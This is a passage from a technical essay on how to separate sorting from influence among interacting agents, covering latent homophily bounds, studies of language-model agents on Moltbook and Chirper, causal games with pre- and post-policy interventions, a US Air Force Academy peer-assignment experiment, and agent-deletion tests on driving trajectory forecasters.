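The most direct remedy is to measure the hidden traits, but this is rarely possible with people. In Ogburn's example of body weight among college students, friends may have bonded over an injury, a love of sugary snacks or admiration for the same celebrity, all of which could affect their weight. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of instant-messaging users that matched people on 46 characteristics, but any other trait could still produce a pattern that looks like contagion. Measuring hidden traits is easier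 with artificial agents, at least for their operator, who has their prompts and knows which models they use.

Shalizi and Thomas also considered using the network to infer the hidden trait. If similar agents cluster together, an agent's cluster may serve as a proxy for the trait its members share. They conclude that this will generally leave some confounding, and that the wrong model of the clusters could increase it.

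Another of their proposals does not use data on links. The analyst randomly divides the agents into two halves and uses the past behaviour of one half to predict the present behaviour of the other, controlling for the second half's own past. After averaging over many random divisions, any remaining predictive power comes from contagion. The average must include divisions with no links between the halves, because discarding them would again select on links.

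This test may have very little statistical power, since most of its predictors are irrelevant agents. It also fails if one agent's hidden traits affect another without passing through recorded behaviour. A common shock would be a problem too. If a platform replaced the language model behind all its agents, each half would help predict the other even if no agent read another's posts.

For the copying problem, Shalizi and Thomas recommend the neutral model, an idea from evolutionary biology. An analyst would simulate agents that sort and copy but whose traits don't affect their choices, then measure how strongly traits and choices are still associated. A much stronger association in the real data would be evidence that the trait affects choices. The conclusion depends on how realistically the simulation represents sorting and copying.

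The remaining option is to accept that the effect can't be identified and calculate how small it might be. Shalizi and Thomas left this to future research, and Clark (2026), in *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily*, has now worked it out for fixed networks observed twice. Take the probability of some behaviour among agents whose neighbour showed it earlier, and divide it by the probability among agents whose neighbour didn't. The true ratio for linked pairs is at least the observed ratio divided by B₁ × B₀, where each factor has the form

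B = ab / (a + b − 1).

Here a is the factor by which the probability of the behaviour varies between hidden types, and b is the factor by which the mix of hidden types can differ from the mix among all linked pairs. B₁ applies to pairs in which the neighbour showed the behaviour, and B₀ to the other pairs. If either a or b is 1, B is also 1, because a hidden trait causes bias only if it affects behaviour and differs between the pairs being compared.

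Clark applied this to the US House of Representatives, which rejected a bank bailout on 29 September 2008 and passed an amended version four days later. Among members who first voted no, the probability of switching to yes, adjusted for party, was 27.3% in pairs where a colleague they had sponsored bills with had already voted yes and 23.7% where the colleague had voted no, a ratio of 1.155.

Some other shared trait, such as ideology, might explain the difference. Clark used party to gauge how strong such a trait might be. For a trait as strong as party, a and b are 1.54 and 1.30 in one factor and 1.82 and 1.31 in the other, which makes the factors about 1.09 and 1.12. Dividing 1.155 by both gives 0.95, which is compatible with no contagion. If the hidden trait is a quarter as strong as party, the bound is 1.131 and its lower 95% confidence limit is 1.018, still above 1. At half the strength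 of party, the limit falls to 0.971. So the evidence for contagion holds only if latent homophily is fairly weak.

In Clark's simulations with a strong hidden influence on behaviour, the unadjusted test found contagion in 31.7% of runs that had none. The adjusted test never made this error, but it was so conservative that it detected real contagion only 2% of the time. The bounds also assume that the hidden trait stays fixed between the two observations, so they don't cover an agent whose operator changes its model in between.

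### Language-model agents on social platforms

Several recent studies have tried to separate sorting from influence among language-model agents. In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) examined Moltbook, a discussion site like Reddit whose users are all AI agents. They selected 42 forums with 377,018 posts and used a text-embedding model to measure how similar the posts were over 18 weeks.

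Posts became significantly more similar in 12 forums and less similar in eight. On average, the forums also developed more distinct vocabularies. To find out whether individual agents were changing, Li and colleagues looked separately at agents active for at least ten weeks. None of the forums that converged overall showed significant convergence among these agents.

However, newcomers already resembled their forum in their first post, with an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen other forum. Agents that fitted in also stayed slightly longer than those that didn't, averaging 3.69 weeks compared with 3.40. Li and colleagues conclude that the forums' distinct styles come mainly from agents joining forums that suit them and staying there.

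The results for long-standing members are good evidence against gradual adaptation. The newcomer results are weaker evidence of sorting, because Moltbook agents write each post with the current thread in view. A language model can match a thread's style immediately, so a newcomer's first post may already be a response to the other agents, and the same agent might write quite differently in another forum. Comparing one agent's posts across several forums would help distinguish a stable style from an immediate response.

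Li and colleagues checked whether agents' public descriptions explained newcomers' similarity to their forums, and found that the descriptions accounted for only 5.6% of the variation. The data did not include the agents' system prompts, which may contain much more information about their interests and style.

Two studies of Chirper.ai, a platform similar to X whose users are all language-model agents, found evidence of both sorting and influence. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow an agent whose posts were similar to their own at the time as to follow a random one. The similarity between linked agents then grew about sixfold over a year. It also grew among 4,805 agents whose creators had not given them a backstory (an initial description of the agent's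 personality).

That comparison makes it less likely that backstories explain the growth. It doesn't rule out other hidden traits, and agents without backstories may depend even more on the language model that runs them. Two agents on the same model could grow more alike because the operator updated it. Hashemi and Macy therefore describe the growth as consistent with influence.

*Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) made the most formal attempt to separate sorting from copying. The study followed 20,080 English-language Chirper agents for 52 weeks and used GPT-4o-mini to score the language of each agent's weekly posts from 0 (stereotypically masculine) to 100 (stereotypically feminine).

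To measure sorting, they modelled which new follow links formed each week. In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation between two agents' scores reduced the odds of a new link by 17.5%. The preference for similar agents then disappeared, reversed slightly between weeks 17 and 32, and returned towards the end of the year.

For influence, they estimated

ΔXᵢₜ = φXᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + γX̄ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + αᵢ + τₜ + εᵢₜ,

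where Xᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is agent i's score in the previous week and X̄ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is the average score of the agents it followed. The term αᵢ absorbs anything constant about the agent, τₜ absorbs changes that affect everyone equally in a given week, and γ measures influence. Because followees may respond to their followers, Fadaei and colleagues used the scores of followees' followees as an instrument. The resulting estimates of γ were 0.07 standard deviations for weeks 33 to 40 and 0.25 for weeks 41 to 48. In the other five periods they were not significant.

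With the term αᵢ, a hidden trait can no longer be mistaken for influence if its effect is constant, but it still can if its effect changes during an eight-week period. Suppose a group of agents that follow each other run on the same model, and an update makes the whole group's language more feminine. Each agent's weekly score is noisy, so the average score of its followees helps to indicate the group's new level. That average would help predict the agent's next score even if the agent never read its followees' posts. The term τₜ doesn't absorb the update's effect, because the update affects only some agents.

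The instrument doesn't solve this problem. If agents follow others that run on the same model, the agents followed by those others probably run on it too, and the update affects all of them. Shalizi and Thomas found that adding a third agent doesn't help in this situation.

Fadaei and colleagues also have to assume that followees' followees affect an agent only through its direct followees. This is doubtful on Chirper, because Hashemi and Macy report that agents can search for posts and list trending ones, so an agent can read posts by accounts it doesn't follow. The instrument was strong in the two periods with significant results, but a strong instrument can still affect the agent by other routes.

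So the Chirper estimates are compatible with influence but don't establish it. A difference in memory may explain the apparent disagreement with Moltbook. Chirper agents remember past interactions, while Moltbook agents don't appear to, and an agent without memory has little means of adapting gradually. No study has tested this explanation.

### A shared base model as a hidden trait

The objection about model updates assumes that an agent's base model, the language model that runs it, affects both its links and its behaviour. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) provides evidence for both effects. Roytburg and Ippolito ran 214 simulations of a small social network using five open-weight models, and rotated the models among personas taken from Moltbook so that the same persona appeared under different models.

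A simple classifier was 92% accurate at identifying which of the five models had written a text, and 90% accurate for personas that were not in its training data. An agent's model also affected whose posts it commented on. Agents running gpt-oss-20b commented on each other's posts 44% more often than random mixing would predict, and on Magistral agents' posts 34% less often.

Every model favoured posts by gpt-oss, and even Magistral agents commented on each other 15% less often than chance, so this isn't simply a preference for one's own kind. If all models had exactly the same preferences, a comment would carry information only about the model of the post's author, and the path between the author's and commenter's hidden traits would stay closed. But gpt-oss agents favoured gpt-oss over Magistral more strongly than Magistral agents did, so a comment carries some information about both models.

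It is therefore reasonable to infer that the base model can act as latent homophily on a platform with several models. Roytburg and Ippolito didn't test whether this biases estimates of contagion, and their networks had at most 40 agents. The size of any bias on Moltbook or Chirper is unknown.

If every agent runs on the same model, the model can't explain why some pairs are linked and others aren't. It can still make agents respond alike to the same news or update, just as a collapsing bridge can make two friends jump at the same time. Shared training data could have a similar effect across different models, though none of these studies tests for it.

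One check is to find a third person who is just as similar but has no influence, an idea that Shalizi and Thomas credit to Felix Elwert and Christakis. For an artificial agent, this could be another agent with the same base model and a similar prompt, whose posts the explained agent has never seen. If that agent's past posts predict the explained agent's behaviour as well as a followee's do, the apparent influence may be entirely due to similarity. The comparison depends on how closely the agents match, and the explained agent may have chosen its followees for similarities beyond model and prompt.

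## When agents change their policies in response to each other

In most of the examples so far, each agent kept one policy, and the difficulty was identifying it. Agents that train together change their policies, so a correct description of one agent can become wrong because another has changed.

### A variable for every rule

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to draw these dependencies. Its main example is a hiring game. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system observes whether the worker went, but not the worker's temperament, and decides whether to offer a job.

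The worker gains 5 from a job offer and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working, or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. A degree is useful to the firm only as possible evidence of the worker's temperament.

An ordinary causal graph of this game has arrows from temperament to education, from education to the job offer, and from all three to the payoffs. It describes what happens once the worker and the firm have chosen their policies, but not how they chose them. Hammond and colleagues therefore pair every variable with a mechanism variable, which represents the rule that determines its value. For the education decision, this rule might be "go only if hard-working". For temperament, it is the probability that a worker is hard-working. They call the result a mechanised game.

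Arrows between the mechanism variables show what each rule depends on. If the worker and the firm each choose the best response to the other's rule, the arrows are:

| Rule | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Worker's education rule | share of hard workers, worker's payoffs, firm's hiring rule |
| Firm's hiring rule | share of hard workers, firm's payoffs, worker's education rule |

No arrow runs from the firm's payoffs to the worker's rule, because a worker who knows the hiring rule does not need to know why the firm chose it. The two rules depend on each other, so this part of the graph contains a loop, although the ordinary graph has none.

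Because of the loop, the game can have several solutions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. Hammond and colleagues list three kinds for this game:

| | Worker | Chance of a job with a degree | Chance of a job without one | Worker's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never goes | anything from 0 to 100% | 100% | 5 |
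| 2 | goes half the time if hard-working, never if lazy | 100% | 80% | 4 |
| 3 | always goes | 100% | anything from 0 to 60% | 3.5 |

In the second, for example, a hard worker gets 5 − 1 = 4 by going to university and 0.8 × 5 = 4 by not going, so has no reason to prefer either.

### Why a policy is not a separate module

Causal models usually assume that mechanisms are independent, meaning that changing one doesn't change the others and knowing one gives no information about the others. Hammond and colleagues note that this assumption fails in games, because strategic agents take each other's decision rules into account when choosing their own.

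This affects a calculation that seemed safe in the crossing example. The surrogate there blended two factors, A's policy and B's behaviour given the light. To predict what happens with a new partner, an analyst could keep the first factor and replace the second. That assumes A's policy stays the same with any partner, which is correct if A has finished learning. If A adapts to the new partner, the prediction is based on a policy that A no longer has.

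Suppose an analyst studies the hiring system in the second equilibrium and reports that it hires everyone with a degree and 80% of those without. The report is accurate, and a degree does cause the system to make an offer. But the firm's payoffs don't depend on degrees, so concluding that the firm values them would be a natural mistake. The rule makes sense only because lazy workers never get a degree. In the first equilibrium, with the same payoffs, the system hires everyone without a degree and may reject everyone who has one.

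The firm's preference for graduates therefore depends on both its own rule and the workers' rule. The firm's payoffs and its method of choosing a rule are the same in all three equilibria, so an explanation that must still hold when the workers change their behaviour would need to describe those.

This is harder for trained agents than for ideal players. A neural network may never reach a best response, and its policy depends on the training algorithm, the data and the random seed as well as on the rewards. The framework of Hammond and colleagues allows other assumptions about how agents choose, including that they settle for an approximately optimal policy. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) restates the model with parameterized functions, which suit agents whose strategies are neural networks. But someone still has to supply the assumption, and knowing an agent's reward function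 isn't enough to work out what it learned.

Two policies can also be linked without either agent adapting to the other, for example through a shared base model. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that agents can independently arrive at similar solutions to similar tasks.

### Changes that agents know about

A post-policy intervention is a change that someone makes after all the agents have fixed their policies, so none of them re-plans. A pre-policy intervention is a change the agents know about before they choose their policies, so they may adapt to it. Hammond and colleagues compute the effect of a post-policy intervention by solving the game and then altering the outcome, and the effect of a pre-policy intervention by altering the game and then solving it. In the graph, a post-policy intervention acts on an ordinary variable, while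 a pre-policy intervention acts on a mechanism variable, from which its effects spread to the other rules.

The difference depends on what the agents know when they choose, not on the order of moves in the game. A trained agent can count as "knowing" about the change if the change was present during training. This extends the definition naturally, because training can adapt a policy to a change that nobody has described to the agent.

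As a post-policy query, suppose someone forces every worker to go to university after the firm has fixed its hiring rule. University costs the average worker 1.5. In the second and third equilibria, the system hires every graduate, so the worker's average payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. In the first, it hires graduates with some probability q, and the payoff is

5q − 1.5,

which can be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. Hammond and colleagues give the two ends of this range as their answer.

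Observing that a worker went to university leads to a different answer, because it rules out the first equilibrium, in which nobody goes, and leaves average payoffs of 4 and 3.5. Forcing a worker to go gives no evidence about which equilibrium the players are in.

As a pre-policy query, suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university regardless of temperament, and the firm knows this before it chooses its hiring rule. A degree now reveals nothing. Hiring a worker at random earns the firm 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 on average, and rejecting one costs it 0.5, so the firm hires everyone. The worker's average payoff is

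5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4.25.

No equilibrium of the original game includes the lottery rule. If the players always play one of these equilibria, even unlimited records of their play won't show how the firm responds to a lottery.

These two queries differ both in the change itself and in whether the firm knows about it. Working out the other two combinations separates the effects:

| Change | Firm doesn't know | Firm knows |
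|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes to university | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A lottery decides who goes | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |

In this game, each question has a single answer if the firm knows about the change, because the firm then has a clear best response to the graduates it will see. Other games may have several equilibria after a change, so Hammond and colleagues define the answer to a causal question as a set, with one value for each equilibrium. An analyst can report the highest and lowest values, or check whether a claim holds in every equilibrium. To report a single value, the analyst needs some reason to expect one equilibrium over the others.

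### Four basic interventions

A change may also be known to some agents and hidden from others. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, cover these mixed cases, and build every intervention from four basic ones:

1. Fix an ordinary variable, or change what it depends on. Forcing workers to go to university is an example.
2. Fix a mechanism variable, as the lottery does with the workers' education rule.
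3. Add an ordinary variable, such as a reference letter that the hiring system can read.
4. Remove an ordinary variable, such as the university option.

Mishra and colleagues prove that this list is sound, meaning that each of the four is a valid causal intervention, and complete, meaning that any causal intervention on a game is equivalent to some combination of them. Someone planning tests of an agent can therefore use the list to check whether they have overlooked a kind of change. The theorem concerns only what is possible in principle, and they note that computing the result of a combination is generally intractable.

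A second theorem shows that, for any set of interventions, the basic steps can be ordered so that each agent chooses its policy when the game matches what that agent can see. This holds even if each agent knows about a different part of the interventions. An intervention is fully pre-policy for an agent that sees all of it and fully post-policy for an agent that sees none of it.

One of their examples, a game of commitment, shows how much this can matter. The leader chooses T or B and the follower chooses L or R. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell:

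| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

T is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower expects T and plays L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader publicly commits to B, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 3. If the leader commits to B in secret, the follower still plays L and the leader gets 1. (Mishra and colleagues give 2 for the secret case, but their own payoffs imply 1.) Switching from T to B therefore gains the leader a point if the follower knows about it and loses a point if not. An analyst who tested the switch in only one of these cases and applied the result to the other would get the sign of the effect wrong.

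Fixing an action can also remove a dependency between rules. If the firm knows that every worker must go to university, its best hiring rule no longer depends on how workers would have chosen. Similarly, an analyst who forces a partner's actions throughout retraining will learn how the explained agent adapts to those actions, but not how it would adapt to a partner that chooses for itself.

### Retraining the crossing

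Suppose car A now learns its policy by reinforcement learning. It earns 2 for going while B yields, 0 for braking and −10 for a collision. A still sees what B does before acting. Three of the rules that A could learn have these average rewards per encounter:

| A's rule | B always enters | B never enters | B enters half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| always brake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| brake when B enters | 0 | 2 | 1 |
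| never brake | −10 | 2 | −4 |

If B always enters during training, "always brake" and "brake when B enters" earn the same reward. They differ only in what A does when B stays out, which never happens. Trying random actions doesn't help A discover the difference, because only B can produce a case where it stays out. The rewards therefore can't determine which rule A learns, and the result depends on things like the network's starting weights and how it generalizes from the situations it has seen.

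A surrogate fitted to this training run would predict that A always brakes. Its fidelity would be perfect, and the analyst might call A timid. This could be misleading in two ways. A may have learned to brake only when B enters, in which case the surrogate is wrong about A's policy, and testing the trained A with a car that stays out would reveal the error. Or A may have learned to brake every time. The same test would then confirm that the surrogate is right about the policy, but A's timidity may still be due to its partner. If B had entered half the time, "brake when B enters" would have been the best rule, and a competent learner would probably have found it.

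Only a pre-policy intervention can answer the second question, which means changing B's policy, retraining A from scratch, and comparing the results. The reverse mistake is also possible. If B never enters during training, "never brake" and "brake when B enters" perform equally well. A surrogate would then describe A as assertive, whether A would yield to an entering car or drive into it.

A partner helps little if its behaviour rarely varies. If B enters in 99% of encounters, the responsive rule earns 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 more per encounter than braking every time, and only one encounter in a hundred gives any evidence of the difference. Whether a learner detects this difference depends on how long it trains and how noisy its rewards are.

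The retraining experiment may have several outcomes even with the same partner. A single run would then show only that its outcome is possible, so the analyst should repeat the training with different random seeds and report how often each policy appears. These frequencies describe the training procedure used, and a different algorithm could produce different frequencies with the same rewards.

The problem gets worse if B is learning too. Suppose each car has to choose before it can see what the other is doing. If B goes with probability b, then going earns A an average of

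2(1 − b) − 10b = 2 − 12b,

which beats braking only if b is below 1/6. The same is true for B. There are three equilibria: A goes and B brakes, B goes and A brakes, or each goes one time in six. A brakes in 0%, 100% or about 83% of encounters, although its rewards are the same in all three cases.

Learners that adjust gradually tend to drift away from the third equilibrium. If B goes slightly more often than one time in six, A does better by braking, and the more A brakes, the more B gains by going. A few chance events early in training could therefore decide which car ends up looking timid. Because the game is symmetric, the difference in the cars' behaviour can't reflect a difference in their goals.

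Developers can deliberately use agents' sensitivity to each other's policies. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives one agent in a team an additional goal and an extra input to guide it, and relies on the other agents to adapt. The aim is to select one equilibrium from several that serve the team's main task equally well. The paper reports that the method was effective in simulated two-dimensional worlds and in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. If guiding one agent can determine which convention the whole team learns, an explanation of an unguided teammate's policy that leaves out the guided agent is missing one of that policy's causes.

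### The Air Force Academy experiment

*From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?* (Carrell, Sacerdote and West, 2013) describes a similar problem with people. The US Air Force Academy assigns its first-year students to squadrons of about 30, who live, eat and study together. For years the assignment had been random, apart from some balancing of demographic groups, so Carrell and colleagues could estimate how students' grades depended on who else was in their squadron.

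They divided students into thirds by the grades predicted from their records at entry. Students in the bottom third did better in squadrons with more high scorers on the verbal part of the SAT, an American admissions test. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such peers was associated with a rise of about 0.046 grade points. The Academy wanted to help these weaker students, so it let the team use the estimates to design squadrons for the classes entering in 2007 and 2008.

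Each year, half of the new students went into 20 randomly composed squadrons, as before. An algorithm sorted the other half into another 20, placing weak students with many students who had high verbal scores. This left the middle students mostly in squadrons of their own.

| Students, by predicted grades | Predicted effect of the design | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| bottom third | +0.053 | −0.061 |
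| middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 |
| top third | +0.003 | −0.012 |

The intended beneficiaries did worse than similar students in the random squadrons. This result is borderline evidence of harm (p = 0.055) but much stronger evidence against the prediction. When Carrell and colleagues simulated the experiment assuming their estimates were right, the effect was negative in only 39 of 1,000 runs, and negative and statistically significant in one run.

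The original estimates don't seem to have been a fluke or out of date. In the new random squadrons, weak students still appeared to benefit from high verbal scorers at least as much as before, although these estimates were imprecise. The relationship apparently held under random assignment but failed in the squadrons the team used it to design. A surrogate could likewise pass every test on fresh data from the original group of agents and fail as soon as someone acted on it.

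Carrell and colleagues attribute the failure to how students regrouped within the squadrons. They asked students who their first-year study partners were. Among weak students in the designed squadrons, the share of study partners who were also weak was 17.1 percentage points higher than in the random squadrons. Choosing partners at random would have produced 12.5 points of this difference, because the designed squadrons contained more weak students and fewer middling ones. The other 4.6 points reflect a stronger tendency to choose similar partners. Weak students also chose high verbal scorers less often than would be expected from the larger number of high scorers available to them.

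Only about a quarter of the students gave usable answers, a year or more after the events, but roommate records show the same pattern. The changed mix of students alone would have made weak students 4.7 percentage points less likely to choose a strong roommate, but they were actually 9.5 points less likely. Even so, Carrell and colleagues say they can't be certain of the cause. They couldn't rule out a related explanation, that weak students benefit from strong ones only when middling students are also present.

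The students may not have changed their policies at all. Perhaps they had always preferred to study with people like themselves, and a random squadron rarely contained enough of them to form a separate group. In that case, their rule for choosing partners stayed the same, and the new squadrons put them in a situation that the earlier data hardly covered. Chance had produced some lopsided squadrons in earlier years, and weak students had generally done no worse in them, which counts somewhat against this reading. On either reading, the estimates combined the effect of having strong students nearby with the students' choices about whom to spend time with, and the designers could control only who was nearby.

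Economists call the general form of this point the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. People choose their behaviour partly in response to the policy they live under, so a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. In Lucas's best-known example, firms produce more when prices rise unexpectedly, because each firm mistakes some of the general rise for higher demand for its own product. In the data, output then rises with inflation. A government that tried to raise output by keeping inflation permanently higher would fail, because firms would come to expect the higher inflation.

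Carrell and colleagues subtitled the working-paper version of their study "The Lucas Critique Meets Peer Effects", but in the published article they describe the regrouping of students as a different mechanism from the one Lucas had in mind.

For artificial agents, the critique applies only if their policies can change. An accurate account of a network with frozen weights and no memory stays accurate until someone retrains the network. But language-model agents can re-plan when a prompt describes their partner, as GPT-5.2 did in the cat-and-dog game. Telling such an agent about a change in its partners can therefore turn a post-policy intervention into a pre-policy one.

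## Removing, overriding and replacing the other agents

Retraining an agent with new partners can show how its partners shaped its policy. It is expensive, though, and often an analyst only wants to know what a finished policy responds to. For that, the analyst can leave A's policy alone and change what surrounds it. In the original crossing, where B reacts to the light and A brakes exactly when B enters, five such interventions give these results:

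| Intervention | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the light at random and let B react | A brakes in 90% of encounters with the light on and 10% with it off, a difference of 0.8 | What would rewiring the light do while B is the other car? |
| Fix B's action and switch the light | A's braking changes by 0 | Does A respond to the light itself? |
| Fix the light and change B's action | A's braking changes by 1 | Does A respond to what B does? |
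| Remove B | A never brakes | Does A ever brake at an empty crossing? |
| Replace B with a car that enters half the time, whatever the light | The surrogate's fidelity falls from 90% to 50% | Does the explanation still hold with this partner? |

Randomizing the light doesn't reveal A's policy. If a coin flip sets the light, nothing else can influence it, so the difference of 0.8 is an effect of the light. But B can still react to the light. The new records contain the same four situations in the same proportions as the old ones. The rule "A brakes when the light is on" still matches A's behaviour in 90% of encounters, so the analyst now has experimental support for a wrong account of A's policy.

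In the version with the hidden traffic computer, the same coin flips would give a difference of 0 even though A's policy is the same, so neither number can describe that policy. Randomizing an input removes the common causes of that input and A's action, but it leaves every path that runs through another agent's reaction.

To close those paths, the analyst has to hold B's action fixed, and usually has to repeat the test with it fixed at other values. Suppose a different car brakes only when B enters and the light is on. If the analyst tests only with B kept out of the crossing, switching the light changes nothing, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that this car ignores the light. With ten two-valued inputs, there are 1,024 combinations to check.

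Removing B shows that A's braking depends on B in some way, but not which feature of B it depends on. A car that braked whenever the light was on and another car was in view would also stop braking if B disappeared.

Replacing the other car reveals the surrogate's flaw only if the analyst checks the surrogate's fidelity. A brakes half the time with either partner, so an analyst who compared only average braking rates would find no change. The result also depends on the replacement, since one that followed the light more closely than B would make the surrogate look more faithful.

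### Deleting vehicles from recordings

The largest tests of removal come from research on driving. A trajectory forecaster uses a map and the recent movements of everything nearby to predict where a vehicle will go over the next few seconds. It resembles a surrogate because developers fit it to reproduce a driver's behaviour, although its purpose is prediction. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) examined whether forecasters depend on road users that don't affect the driver.

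Labellers watched 20-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recordings made by self-driving cars, and marked every car, cyclist and pedestrian whose presence would influence how a human drove the self-driving car. Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counted as "causal" if at least one of them marked it. Labellers were asked to include doubtful cases, since the aim was to be sure that the remaining agents were irrelevant. On average, 13% of the agents in a scene counted as causal, and 24% of those were marked by only one labeller.

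Roelofs and colleagues then deleted agents by marking their data as invalid at every time step. They did not have anyone drive the scene again without those agents, but if the agents were irrelevant, the recorded path should still be the right answer.

Each forecaster proposed six paths, and its error was the average distance between the car's actual path and the closest of the six. Deleting all the non-causal agents changed this error by 0.1 m or less in most cases, with a long tail of changes from 1 m to 8 m. A predicted path can move without getting closer to the actual path or further from it, so these figures don't measure how much the predictions themselves changed.

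The change in average error greatly understates the effect of deleting agents. For the forecaster MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.376 m to 0.395 m, because deletion improved the prediction in 43% of cases. The average absolute change in error was 0.141 m, or 37.5% of the original error. Across the six forecasters tested, this share ranged from 25% to 38%.

| Agents deleted | Average change in error, six forecasters |
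|---|---|
| all causal agents | 0.145 m |
| all non-causal agents | 0.131 m |
| as many non-causal agents as there are causal ones | 0.051 m |
| all stationary agents | 0.089 m |

Roelofs and colleagues found that deleting the irrelevant agents had almost as much effect as deleting the relevant ones, mainly because there were many more of them. When they deleted equal numbers of each, deleting the relevant agents had nearly three times the effect. The forecasters therefore distinguished between the two groups, though imperfectly.

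The figure for causal agents is hard to interpret because the recording still shows the driver responding to vehicles that were removed from the forecaster's input. A faithful forecaster should predict a different path, so its measured error should rise.

### Unnatural scenes and fallible labels

One objection is that a street with most of its traffic removed may be unlike anything in the forecaster's training data. Roelofs and colleagues raise this possibility, and *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the general argument. Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and an analyst explains its answers by replacing the word with a blank marker. The model never saw the marker in training, so its output for the marker depends largely on its random starting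 weights and its designers' choices. Replacing the word certainly caused the change in output, but the change mostly doesn't reflect what the model learned from data, which is what people expect an explanation to show.

The same could happen at the crossing if A were a neural network that had never encountered it empty. Its behaviour after B's removal might depend more on its random seed than on what it had learned about B. Fixing B's action is safer because all four combinations of light and action already occur in the record.

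Hase and colleagues recommend including altered inputs in training, which lowered their text classifiers' accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. Roelofs and colleagues similarly dropped stationary agents at random while training one forecaster. Its average change after deletion fell from 0.226 m to 0.183 m, and its error on untouched scenes also fell, from 0.900 m to 0.819 m. This suggests that unfamiliarity accounts for some of the sensitivity. It may account for more than this reduction indicates, since each stationary agent had only a 10% chance of being dropped, and nearly empty scenes would have remained rare. However, the retrained forecaster is a different model, so testing it can't show what the original relied on.

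Another reply is that quiet roads exist, so a forecaster that fails on them has a real fault. This is a good reply if the purpose is to test safety, but a weaker one if it is to explain what the forecaster does in ordinary traffic.

In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) also criticize the labels. Labellers marked only direct influences, so in a queue of five cars they were supposed to mark only the one directly ahead. They also judged agents one at a time, whereas the test deleted agents in groups. If two pedestrians block a road, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lets the car drive on. A forecaster that changes its prediction when both disappear is therefore correct. An analyst who tests agents one at a time can wrongly conclude that the car responds to neither pedestrian.

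Rahimi and colleagues avoided relying on labels by simulating crowds of pedestrians who follow known rules for avoiding collisions. They removed one pedestrian, ran the scene again, and measured how far another pedestrian's path changed. The remaining pedestrians could react to the absence, which they can't do in an edited recording. The researchers compared the true effects with those implied by six forecasters. The average discrepancy was between 0.02 and 0.05 for pedestrians who had no real effect, and between 0.33 and 0.72 for those who had one. The strongest forecaster tended to underestimate real influences, especially indirect ones.

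In these simulations, missing a real influence was a bigger problem than inventing a false one. But the error from inventing false influences is easy to keep low, since a forecaster that ignored every other agent would score zero on it. Similarly, *Curb Your Attention* (2024) varied how many other agents its forecaster could attend to and found that versions attending to fewer were more robust to the deletion of non-causal agents. A good score on this kind of removal test therefore means little unless the forecaster also responds to the causal agents.

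### What newer forecasters do

*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the deletion test on two later forecasters, MTR and EDA. Deleting causal agents changed MTR's error by 61.7% and EDA's by 72.7%, while deleting non-causal agents changed them by 12.7% and 17.0%. In the 2022 tests, both kinds of deletion had produced almost the same range of changes. The comparison is rough because Jost and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the data, but it suggests that later forecasters are much better at separating relevant from irrelevant agents.

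Their other results are less reassuring. They estimated each agent's Shapley value, which is the average change in prediction quality from adding that agent to every possible subset of the others. They also trained five copies of a forecaster called QEANet, differing only in the random seed. Repeated runs of a single copy mostly gave the same results about which agents improved the prediction, but agreement between the five copies was little better than chance. In MTR, the agents that people had labelled causal were only slightly more likely than others to improve the prediction.

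Each copy may have learned to use different agents. Alternatively, based on the argument of Hase and colleagues, the differences may come from calculating Shapley values, which involves deleting agents in many unnatural combinations. Random seeds should matter most on those inputs. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. Either way, a finding that one trained network relies on a particular cyclist may not hold for another network trained the same way.

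A control in *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of an apparent effect can come from the choice of scenes. The study took the 15% of scenes with the most background agents, deleted those agents, and compared forecasters' errors with their errors on ordinary scenes. Four forecasters did 23% to 35% worse. A simple baseline that receives no information about other agents did 6% worse. The deletions can't have affected it, so the crowded scenes must have been harder to predict for other reasons. For errors in the final position, the baseline did 12% worse and the others 21% to 27%. Subtracting the baseline's percentage from the others' would be too crude, because its errors were much larger to begin with. Still, a control that cannot respond to the deletion takes little work to add and would be useful in any removal test.

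### Policies with named quantities inside

Instead of changing the other agent, an analyst can change what the explained agent takes the other agent to be doing. This is simplest if the policy has a place where that information must appear. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, describes concept bottleneck policies, which work in two stages:

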